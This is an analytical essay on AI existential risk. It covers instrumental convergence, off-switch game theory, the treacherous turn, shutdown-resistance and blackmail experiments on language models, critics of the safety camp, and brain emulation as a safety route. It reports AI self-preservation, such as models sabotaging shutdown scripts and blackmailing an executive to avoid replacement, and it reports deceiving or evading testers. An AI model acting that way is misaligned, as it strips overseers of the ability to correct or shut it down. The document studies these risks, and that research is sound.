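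It is less clear that today's AI fits this description. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that nothing in the design of language models obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising anything. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thinks capable systems will come to fit the description anyway. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, he imagines an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will pay for three journeys and end up where it started. Rivals can exploit such an agent, so it has a reason to remove these inconsistencies until it acts as if it were maximising a single measure of value.

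But consistency only restricts how preferences fit together. A machine that always prefers to do what its user last asked can be consistent without having any plans for the world. So Omohundro gives a good reason to expect capable machines to pursue their goals efficiently, but a weaker one to expect those goals to be ambitious. Commercial demand may be a stronger reason to expect ambitious goals, since customers will pay for an agent that can pursue a large project for days without supervision.

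The second step is easiest to see with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reasons that if being turned off means playing no chess, the robot should try to stay on. If it plays ten games a day and there is a 1% chance each day that its owner will switch it off for good, it can expect to play about 1,000 more games. Spending a day disabling the switch loses it ten games, but if this cuts the daily risk to 0.1%, it can then expect to play about 10,000. A robot that cares only about chess will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

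*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the same reasoning to money and computers. The robot would benefit from chess books, tutors and more computing power, so it has a reason to rob banks and break into other machines. It would also benefit from scattering copies of itself, so that losing one matters less. Omohundro compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He had expected audiences to discuss safe designs, but some people stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

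This is an example of instrumental convergence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources among the goals that machines would share. How useful these are to a machine depends on what it is trying to do. A robot built to play one game and then stop has little reason to rob a bank. A weak robot that robs one will probably get caught, so it would do better not to try. The second step is therefore convincing only for machines with large or open-ended goals and enough ability to get away with pursuing them.

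Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter published in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, thought the greatest danger of AI was that people "conclude too early that they understand" it. He distinguished two ways an attempt to give a machine a good goal can fail. In a philosophical failure, programmers give the machine the goal they intended, but the goal is bad. In a technical failure, the intended goal is fine, but the machine ends up with a different one. His example of a technical failure was a proposal to teach machines to recognise happy faces and to make such happiness their aim. A powerful machine might satisfy this aim by filling the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

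The same mistake can happen in more ordinary ways. Omohundro notes that if the chess robot's programmers tell it to maximise the number in its record of games won, it can raise the number and stop playing. Russell has warned that social media programs built to maximise clicks can do so partly by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. These examples show why a goal can look fine until a capable machine pursues it, though it is fair to complain that advice to avoid both kinds of failure says little about how to do so.

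Programmers normally find such mistakes by testing, and then fix them. That is harder here, because a machine with a reason to keep its goal also has a reason to hide it from anyone who might change it. In what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, a weak machine with bad goals behaves well because bad behaviour would get it switched off, and changes its behaviour only when nobody can stop it. Until then, its test results would look just like those of a machine with good goals.

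If this is right, safety research has to come first, and builders can't count on investors to wait for it. Russell estimates that AI that could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living would be worth $13.5 quadrillion today, far more than anyone has spent on developing it.

Someone who gives each of the first three steps of the argument an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all three hold at 12.5%, which is enough to justify a lot of research. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further. It says that if people build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", and it calls for an aggressive policy response. Someone would have to give each of the three steps about 80% to reach even a 50% chance that all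 three hold.

### Russell's proposal to redefine AI

Russell thinks the mistake lies in the standard model itself. It makes sense to call people intelligent when they achieve their own objectives, but people have no reason to build machines that achieve the machines' objectives. He proposes to redefine the aim of AI as building machines that pursue our objectives. Since those objectives are in us, the machine can't know exactly what they are and should remain uncertain about them. It learns about them from human behaviour, including commands, choices and even failures to act.

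The uncertainty matters only if the machine can learn. If a machine has to choose between tea and coffee for a stranger and cannot find out anything more, it may as well serve whichever is better on average. If it can ask, that is no longer good enough. Russell and his colleagues describe such situations as assistance games, in which a person and a machine both try to get what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is.

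The redefinition would affect most of AI research, because researchers would have to remove the assumption of a known objective from work on search, planning and learning. Russell acknowledges that much remains unsolved. When someone loses at chess, a machine that assumes people are rational may conclude that they wanted to lose. People also want conflicting things, and their wishes change, so a machine must decide whose wishes to serve and whether those of 2022 or 2035 count for more. A villain could also still build the old kind of machine, a problem Russell compares to malicious software, which is also unsolved.

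### When would a machine let us switch it off?

The best-known result of this approach concerns Turing's power switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing human control, such as disabling the switch.

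Neth retells an example of Russell's in which Rob, a software assistant, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob does best by asking and letting Alice stop it.

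In general, if *U* is what the action is worth to the person, acting is worth the average of *U* and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), because the person blocks whatever would harm them. Asking is therefore never worth less than acting or doing nothing, and it is worth more than both whenever *U* could turn out either positive or negative. But for a machine whose fixed goal was to book the hotel, asking could only reduce the chance of success.

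This works only if Rob is uncertain about what Alice wants. If Rob were sure that the hotel was worth 10 to her, asking would gain nothing, and it would lose something if she might answer wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a machine without uncertainty will disable its off switch. Sometimes a machine should do this. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool alone. Too much uncertainty is also bad, because a machine that is completely uncertain about what people want is useless to them.

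The result can also fail because of mistakes in communication. In a second version of the example, Neth makes Rob more confident, with values from −10 to 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking 40.5. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she doesn't know her own mind. Asking is then worth 0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5, or 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε is above about 1.2%, Rob should book without asking. In the original example, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, and asking remains best until ε reaches about 31%. So the more confident a machine is, rightly or wrongly, the fewer mistakes it takes to make it ignore people.

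It can be wrong because of a bug, for instance. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a machine that can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the machine count the −50 as 54. A machine with this bug takes the gamble whatever anyone tells it. The result is −50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5, and the other cases can't make up for that. Adding an instruction to shut down doesn't help, because the buggy machine calculates no benefit from obeying. This limitation is serious because people most need an off switch when the machine is faulty.

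A switch that overrides the machine raises the average to 0.9, but Carey shows that a machine that can avoid such a switch will do so. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another approach, making the machine indifferent to shutdown by compensating it for whatever it would lose. In Carey's example, this fails if the machine can gain even a little by avoiding the switch, perhaps by using its parts for something else. If the compensation is too generous, the machine shuts down straight away. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that indifference is the wrong thing to expect, because a machine that cares about respecting people's preferences would also care about whether it had dodged an order.

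The result can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. In an example by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the user knows which version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

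| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only when she has the new system, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better, averaging (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, if the assistant asks only about the new code and runs the old code without asking, since the old code can do little harm. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, always asking would average (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and she could safely have the final say. But Garber and colleagues also find cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, makes the machine defer less.

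Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI will be safe. Interesting proofs need strong assumptions that real machines may not satisfy, while weaker assumptions cover more machines but prove very little. These models also differ from the systems companies sell, because nobody knows how to reliably give a language model this kind of uncertainty. The off-switch result is best seen as evidence that control can be a subject for ordinary AI research, with theorems and counterexamples, and it gives builders something to work on long before they have a dangerous machine.

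### Do current models resist shutdown?

Two experiments from 2025 tested whether language models behave at all like the chess robot. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the researchers warned the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the computer down. In early tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. It still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs when told to allow the shutdown. In later tests with more models, the sabotage rate reached 97% in some conditions and depended heavily on the wording.

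Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the cause and suspected confusing instructions. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the models they tested complied. This makes a desire to survive an unlikely explanation, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on such a desire. A model that disables a script to finish its maths behaves like a chess robot that disables a switch to keep playing. The experiment gives some support to the second step but counts against the third, at least for these models, because a clearer instruction was enough to correct them.

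Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email at a fictional firm and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models also tried blackmail when the firm's goals had not changed and replacement was the only threat. This fits the prediction that machines will protect their ability to act.

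But the scenario left the models few other options and made the compromising information obvious. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 7% of those in which it said it was being tested, a worrying difference for anyone who relies on tests. Companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages don't describe current ones. The results still show that a model can take harmful steps to stay in operation without anyone asking it to.

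### Hanson: no single machine will take over

Robin Hanson, an economist who studies brain emulation, doubts that one AI system will suddenly leave everyone else behind. His 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on this question became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is their word for the sound of an AI taking off. Hanson thinks progress usually comes from many small improvements, which spread between firms as people copy, buy and steal them. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to rewrite itself would be a new kind of thing. He argued that fairly modest evolutionary changes to an ape's brain gave humans abilities no other ape has matched.

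Whether one project could overtake everyone else depends largely on how quickly improvements spread. If a project starts with 1% of the world's AI capability and doubles it every month, while everyone else's doubles every year, it will overtake the rest of the world combined in a little over seven months. If the others can copy its improvements and grow just as fast, its share will stay at 1%. So far the evidence mostly favours Hanson, since several companies have models of similar ability and use similar methods. Bensinger and colleagues point out that in Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But others soon built programs that were just as strong.

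Even if Hanson is right, safety research would still be worth doing, since a thousand machines with slightly wrong goals might push people aside as effectively as one. But people would have more chances to notice and fix mistakes, and they could test solutions on real systems. Hanson would also rely more on law than on shared values, as people do when they trade with strangers. This works as long as the machines need a legal system that also protects people, so the safety camp has to reply that the machines might eventually stop needing it.

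### Gebru and Torres: the safety camp is part of the problem

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the people who warn about AGI and the people who build it share an ideology. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they named it TESCREAL, after a group of movements including transhumanism, cosmism, effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future). They trace its ideals to twentieth-century eugenics. They say the safety camp helped make AGI look inevitable and supported some of the companies now racing to build it. Meanwhile, they argue, existing AI systems are built by exploiting poorly paid workers and using artists' work without permission, and they discriminate against marginalised people.

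The historical claim is partly true. Yudkowsky founded his institute to speed up the development of superintelligence, and Goertzel, who calls himself a cosmist, was its director of research. O'Sullivan (2025) makes a similar complaint in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* about technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Such warnings can help a company attract money and influence.

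But an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. In 1960 Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose, and he was worried about bottle factories and missiles. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that company bosses may have selfish reasons for their warnings but think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The charge of shared ideology also doesn't fit Bensinger and his colleagues well today, because they want the companies to stop.

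Gebru and Torres's most useful argument is an engineering one, that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should do in every situation. They would rather developers built systems for well-defined tasks. The safety camp also thinks that nobody can completely specify a general machine's goal, and on either view a program that can only play chess is safer. The two sides disagree about whether developers will settle for such systems. If developers won't, someone has to work on the safety of the general ones.

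The complaint about neglect is harder to answer in full. A dollar spent studying scheming in AI systems can't also pay a lawyer for underpaid data workers. Some work serves both safety and ethics, such as finding out why a trained network rejected a loan application. But a safety researcher who never does such work can't answer Gebru and Torres just by pointing out that it exists.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan: strengthen society first

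Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI's potential seriously but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes the world. They chart people's views on two axes, how seriously people take AI's power and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They say many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics score high on the first and low on the second. Both groups expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Defenders of existing institutions score low on the first and high on the second. The three researchers want more work that takes both AI's power and the obstacles seriously.

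Medicine is their main example. AI may find new drugs quickly, but patients still have to wait years for clinical trials, so someone who wants cures should find out whether regulators can speed up trials without making them less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for this outlook in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

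Kapoor and colleagues call alignment "only one part" of a broad set of defences, and resilience the most neglected. They expect powerful models to remain widely available. If so, a company that aligns its own model perfectly won't stop a criminal from using someone else's, but secure computers and good backups protect a hospital whichever model the criminal uses. Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a new research organisation to work on such questions, so they have an interest in calling them neglected, much as safety researchers have an interest in calling their own questions neglected.

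They also doubt that AI is about to take over AI research. In their tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written, and they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. This is evidence against an imminent intelligence explosion, but it comes from tests of mid-2026 models. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

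A safety advocate can accept nearly all of this and still object to the order of priorities. Resilience works best against harms that society can recover from, such as an attack on a city's power grid, and humanity cannot recover from extinction. Obstacles also slow honest people more than others, since a drug company has to wait for a regulator and a machine breaking into a bank does not. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent progress on both governance and alignment. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that attackers face practical obstacles too and that defenders will have the same AI. Whether that is right is a factual question, and the answer may differ between computer viruses and biological ones.

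### Facts, and whose harms count

Much of the argument between these camps is about facts, so evidence could change their minds. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about how fast improvements spread, and Kapoor and colleagues disagree with both AI executives and those executives' fiercest critics about how well institutions will hold up. If a company used AI to pull years ahead of its rivals, that would count against Hanson's position. Ten years of rapid AI progress without a loss of control would count against Bensinger's.

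Other disagreements would remain. Hanson is more relaxed than Yudkowsky about descendants whose values differ from ours, since our own values would have puzzled our ancestors. Kapoor and colleagues give more weight than most safety researchers to people who go without a useful technology, and they complain about resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to decide how much it matters that people would go without its benefits.

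Unlike the safety camp, Gebru and Torres regard extinction by AGI as speculation, and they object to putting people who may never exist ahead of people whom AI is harming now. The second objection matters less the more likely extinction is. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, prevention is urgent even for someone who gives future generations no weight, because the dead would include the poor and marginalised people whom Gebru and Torres want to protect. If the chance is one in a million, the case for putting extinction first would have to rest on future generations, and Gebru and Torres would have a much stronger case.

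## Is brain emulation a safer route than AI?

Some people who take the danger from AI seriously would rather copy human minds than design artificial ones. If they are right, research on brain emulation is safety work, and a company such as Eon Systems could answer the charge that it neglects safety by arguing that its product is safer than AI. But the research could be dangerous even if the copied minds are safe.

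### Why a copied mind might be safer

People have long lived with human minds and know roughly what such minds want and how they go wrong. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls emulations a "relatively known quantity" compared with AI. An emulation of a particular person would start with that person's goals and affections, so nobody would have to work out how to program them. Salamon illustrated the drawback of this approach with a picture of marching soldiers.

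Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that mistakes would matter less with emulation. Brains tolerate small disturbances, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. Billions of human-level minds also already exist, and none has taken over the world, so one more needn't cause an immediate disaster, though this is no longer reassuring once the emulation starts copying itself.

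Salamon does not expect emulations to replace AI permanently. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so a world with emulations is "not a stable state". She hopes the emulated researchers would design it more carefully. Her example is a country four years ahead of its rivals, as she says America was with the atomic bomb. If its emulated researchers think a thousand times faster than people, they have four thousand years to work on safety before anyone catches up.

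Emulated researchers would also find it easier to keep up with their own experiments. When computers become ten times faster, a human researcher sees an AI program run ten times faster. An emulated researcher also speeds up tenfold, so the program seems no faster than before.

Bostrom was more doubtful in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he saw a problem with each of three supposed advantages of emulations. People understand how human minds perform, but they know much less about how a modified one would behave. Emulations may inherit human values, but preserving those values might require a more faithful copy than useful work does. For example, a company might sell an emulated accountant that adds correctly but lacks the original's honesty. Emulations might also lead to a slower intelligence explosion, which would give people more time to respond but also make several rival powers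 more likely to emerge, an outcome Bostrom thought would be bad.

He still expected emulations to help control the AI that came after them, because it is probably easier to control a machine that is only slightly cleverer than its controllers. He concluded that emulation probably makes the first arrival of machine intelligence safer, but that more powerful AI would follow. He found it unclear whether emulation followed by AI is less risky than AI alone.

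### What brain research might produce first

The research needed for emulation could produce neuromorphic AI before it produces an emulation. Suppose a team that wants to copy a brain discovers how neurons store new memories. An AI company could build that mechanism into its own system without copying the rest of the brain. The system would become more capable but would have none of the compassion of the person whose brain the team studied.

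Eth describes the danger with a J-shaped curve that plots how safe an AI is against how closely it resembles a human brain. At first, safety falls as the resemblance grows, because brain-like systems are messy and so harder to align. Safety rises again only when the copy is close enough to include human values. A project that gets most of the way to an emulation and then runs out of money could leave the world near the curve's lowest point.

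*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) favours copying only selected features of the brain. It accepts that a detailed brain model may have human-like values and may fail in human-like ways, but notes that humans also wage war and favour their own group. It therefore prefers to build only the brain's good features into AI, such as its robust perception and capacity for cooperation. This is a form of neuromorphic AI, the kind of AI that Bostrom and Eth fear most. Its safety depends on whether researchers can separate the good features from the rest, and whether AI companies will adopt those that make a system kinder as eagerly as those that make it more capable.

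It is difficult to speed up emulation without also speeding up neuromorphic AI. According to Salamon, emulation mainly requires computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which also help brain-like AI. Eth's answer is to favour research that collects details over research that explains principles, since an emulation needs more detail and neuromorphic AI needs more understanding. He particularly recommends tiny probes that could record what happens inside the synapses of a living brain, and doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without them. But he admits these probes would help neuroscience in general.

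Mineault and colleagues think it is impractical, and perhaps impossible, to measure the physiology of every cell and synapse in one brain. They expect researchers to estimate many of these properties with machine learning. If the estimates come from training the model to perform well, the safety argument for emulation is weaker, because a model can perform well without working like a human brain.

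Even a perfect emulation of one person would soon be copied many times. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley observes that a billionaire who leads people badly will usually fail to build a successful organisation. An emulation could avoid this problem by staffing its organisation with copies that share its aims, so a thousand times the resources could give it a thousand times the capacity, whatever its character.

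Competition might also change what emulations are like. Eckersley worried that it would favour the ones that work without rest, attack first or copy themselves as often as they can. Eth, drawing on Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, expects a market for emulated labour to favour clever, patient and careful minds, which would help with AI safety. But he adds that fiercer competition might lead firms to treat safeguards as optional.

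### Why slower computers and better locks might help

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the problems involved. Their main finding is that emulation looks safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

Suppose that the price of computing halves every two years and that a government can afford to run ten emulations today. If the technology arrives now, the government will have ten emulations, then twenty in two years and forty in four, so people have time to notice problems and pass laws. If it arrives in twenty years, the same budget will pay for about 10,000 emulations on the first day. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many possible histories of the technology, varying the progress of scanning,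 computing, neuroscience and funding, and found that "extreme overshoots" were possible, in which the world has far more computing power than the first emulation needs.

This argument conflicts with Salamon's, at least when both are applied to the same emulations at the same time. Emulations on slow computers are less likely to overwhelm society, but they are also less useful for making AI safe. If they think at ordinary human speed, a four-year lead gives them four years of thinking time rather than four thousand.

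Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, more tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, since more people would then be emulated at the start. If laboratories have stored scans of 500 people by the time someone learns to run them, all 500 could be emulated at about the same time. If understanding comes first, the first person scanned could make thousands of copies of themselves before a second person is scanned. However, scanning first could leave neuroscience as the last obstacle, and emulations might then arrive suddenly, as Sandberg and Bostrom warned in their roadmap. This may be why Eckersley and Sandberg call the prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

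Computer security matters because an emulation cannot run without processors. If owners can protect their processors, an emulation that wants a thousand copies of itself must rent machines to run them, which takes money and the owners' consent. If processors are easy to steal, it can break into a data centre, fill it with copies of itself and use them to break into the next one. A thief could also steal the emulation of a brilliant engineer and run it as a slave. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights, and more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if they cannot.

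Weak security also gives rivals a reason to attack first. Suppose two groups of emulations can each erase the other in a surprise attack. Each group values peace at 1, a successful first strike at 0.8 and being erased at 0. If a group thinks the other will attack with probability *p*, waiting is worth 1 − *p*, so it should strike once *p* is above 20%. The other group can do the same calculation, and its fear of being attacked makes it more likely to attack. If good backups let a victim keep 0.6, waiting is worth 1 − 0.4*p*, and neither group should strike unless it thinks *p* is above 50%.

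The value of openness also depends on computer security. If computers are secure, publishing emulation methods and software lets many groups use them, so no company or government gets a monopoly. Publishing them when computers are insecure helps anyone who can steal processors build an army of emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg found some arguments that good security is possible, so they tentatively favoured open research.

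That judgment looks harder to defend in 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face. Openness also lets developers of neuromorphic AI read the published research, a drawback that better security can't remove.

### The 2019 workshop

The Carboncopies Foundation brought several of these arguments together at its March 2019 workshop on AI safety. Its founder, Randal Koene, who believes that people must become software to compete with AI, asked whether emulation would reduce the danger or add to it. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports that Koene raised two worries about his own programme: that a single malicious person might upload themselves and dominate everyone else, and that brain research might reveal the insight that makes a dangerous AI possible.

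Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has helped set up organisations that study threats to humanity, doubted that emulation would let people keep up. He compared it to trying to help horses compete with cars. He also thought emulations might gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity, which could set off the runaway growth that people usually fear from AI.

Sandberg was less worried that emulation research would speed up AI. He and Koene concluded that it wouldn't necessarily, because a team can copy the low-level behaviour of neurons without learning how they produce intelligence. This is a fair reply to Bostrom's fear of neuromorphic AI if the team only copies. It is less convincing if the team has to test its model on small pieces of brain, find the causes of errors and fix them, because the team will then learn a good deal about how those pieces work.

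Ben Goertzel called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected engineered systems to do better. Salamon compared the brain's design to "spaghetti code" (a tangled program), which partly supports his view. But a mind that is hard to improve is also less likely to improve itself out of control, which Eth counts among the reasons to prefer emulations. Tallinn's comparison with horses raises a more serious problem. If engineered AI improves faster, emulations can supervise it only if they have a long head start or someone holds the AI back.

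### When would a push for emulation lower the risk?

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose that without any special effort, ordinary AI arrives first and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A big push for brain emulation would produce emulations first with probability *q*, and otherwise neuromorphic AI. The chance of catastrophe is 30% with neuromorphic AI and 5% with emulations, followed by a further 10% from the AI that the emulations later build.

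If emulations come first, humanity has to survive both dangers, so the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. That is lower than the 20% risk without a push, but a push might produce neuromorphic AI instead, with a risk of 30%. If *q* is the chance that a push succeeds, the total risk with a push is 0.145*q* + 0.30(1 − *q*), which is below 20% only if *q* is more than about 65%. A push with an even chance of success would raise the total risk to about 22%.

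In general, if *B* is the risk without a push, *N* the risk from neuromorphic AI and *E* the total risk when emulations come first, *q* must be greater than (*N* − *B*) / (*N* − *E*). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | *q* must be higher than |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 65% |
| Neuromorphic AI has a 25% risk | 48% |
| Neuromorphic AI has a 40% risk | 78% |
| AI built after emulations has a 5% risk | 49% |
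| AI built after emulations has a 15% risk | 93% |
| Risk without a push is 15% | 97% |
| Risk without a push is 25% | 32% |

The more dangerous someone thinks ordinary AI is, the more reason they have to risk a push for emulation. Someone who puts the risk without a push at 30% or more should support a push however small *q* is, because on these numbers even neuromorphic AI would be no worse.

Much also depends on how far emulations would make later AI safer. If they reduced its risk from 20% to only 16%, pushing for emulation would raise the total risk even if it were certain to produce emulations first, because the emulations themselves would add 5%, more than the 4 points they removed. The case for emulation as a safety measure therefore needs Salamon's careful emulated researchers, not just emulations that are fairly harmless.

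### Would controlling an emulation wrong it?

The techniques that would make emulations easy to control could seem objectionable to the emulated person. Salamon suggested that operators could repeatedly restart someone from the beginning, test them carefully and confine them to a narrow role. She compared this to a panopticon, a prison whose guards can watch every inmate, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it.

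Bradley and Saad use the story of Emma, an emulation, to show what such control might involve. OpenMind, the company that makes her, tricks her into thinking she has escaped and gives her what look like chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It makes her feel stress or fear whenever she has a forbidden thought, until she stops having it. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive, and gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values.

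OpenMind has a safety reason for nearly all of this, since its tests are of little use if Emma recognises them or has learned to pass them. But by this stage she has the mental abilities of an adult human, and Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. They add that a mind shaped so strangely might suffer harms that no human can imagine.

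OpenMind could claim that it deleted versions of Emma in self-defence. Bradley and Saad reply that many of those versions were too confused to threaten anyone, and that OpenMind created the danger itself. The company could also try to compensate Emma with a great deal of pleasure. In response, they cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her. A pleasant life for the final Emma also does nothing for the versions that OpenMind deleted.

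Bradley and Saad don't rule out aligning an emulation ethically. A company might do better by copying one well-informed volunteer, whose emulation, unlike Emma, would remember consenting to confinement and monitoring. But if the emulation withdrew its consent after a week, the company would have to either release it before testing was finished or keep it imprisoned though it had committed no crime.

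Using a cruder copy would not solve the problem, because a copy so crude that nobody need worry about its feelings would give people little reason to trust its values. The more closely an emulation resembles a human being, the more reason there is to expect it to have human values, but the worse it is to treat it the way Emma is treated. The company could instead do without the controls and trust the emulation, but then everyone's safety would depend on the volunteer's character and the quality of the scan.

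### Can emulation still come first?

In Emma's story, set in 2080, emulation arrives first because governments banned the most advanced AI after a series of disasters in the 2030s. Few experts expect emulation to arrive first without such a ban. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about computers capable of subjective experience. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be conscious in principle, with a median estimate of 88%. But their median probabilities for what the first conscious computer would be were 50% for a machine learning system, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for something else, such as neuromorphic AI, and 20% for there never being one.

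The survey was about consciousness, not which technology will become powerful first, and Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. The results are still relevant to the illustrative example. Excluding machine learning, brain simulations beat the other systems by only 3 to 2, which corresponds to a *q* of 60%. That is slightly below the 65% threshold, though a determined effort might improve the odds.

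The most detailed recent forecast is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post that relies heavily on the 2025 emulation report. It gives the mid-2040s as the earliest expert date for a human emulation, and notes that such forecasts generally mean simulating a brain for a few seconds. Its author wrote it with help from an AI model and calls many of the estimates rough. But the main conclusion, that emulation is behind AI, doesn't depend on their accuracy. Nobody has yet emulated a mouse brain, and a human brain is about 2,400 times larger, while AI already meets the looser definitions of AGI.

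AI could speed up emulation too. Salamon raised the possibility that a partly controlled AGI might build emulations, which would then design a safer successor. The forum post estimates that even with AGI's help, a human emulation would take at least six months and more realistically over a year. Scientists would have to grow neurons for experiments, test the method on mice, and then prepare and scan a human volunteer's brain. Greater machine intelligence couldn't make the chemicals work instantly. Scientists would also have to learn how neurons change over hours and days, because if they got this wrong, the volunteer might wake up "effectively drunk or insane".

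The first emulations would also be slow and expensive. The post estimates that each would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, cost about $40,000 an hour, and think at most five times faster than a person. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would allow twenty years of thinking. Eckersley and Sandberg might find this slowness reassuring, but an AI company would have little reason to hire emulations when its own models are far cheaper.

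Funding emulation now would therefore change the risk very little in either direction. The post estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by about a third of a month and AI by about a day. The illustrative example gives a similar result if we assume a 95% chance that ordinary AI arrives first regardless of what anyone does. Even if *q* is 80% in the remaining cases, the push lowers the total risk by only about 0.12 percentage points.

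A long international halt to advanced AI would improve emulation's chances, and the forum post presents this as the best case for investing in emulation. But governments that could enforce a halt long enough to emulate a human could also use that time to make ordinary AI safer.

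## Do safety commitments change what AI companies do?

If brain emulation cannot arrive in time to help, safety depends mostly on the companies building AI now. The leading ones all say they take the danger seriously. A company can say this without changing what it does, so better evidence comes from what it gives up for safety, such as a product it could have sold, computing power it could have used to make its models more capable, or the freedom to keep inspectors out. Even these acts may not be motivated by safety, since a company may withhold a model that disobeys its users simply because nobody would buy it.

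### What the founders said

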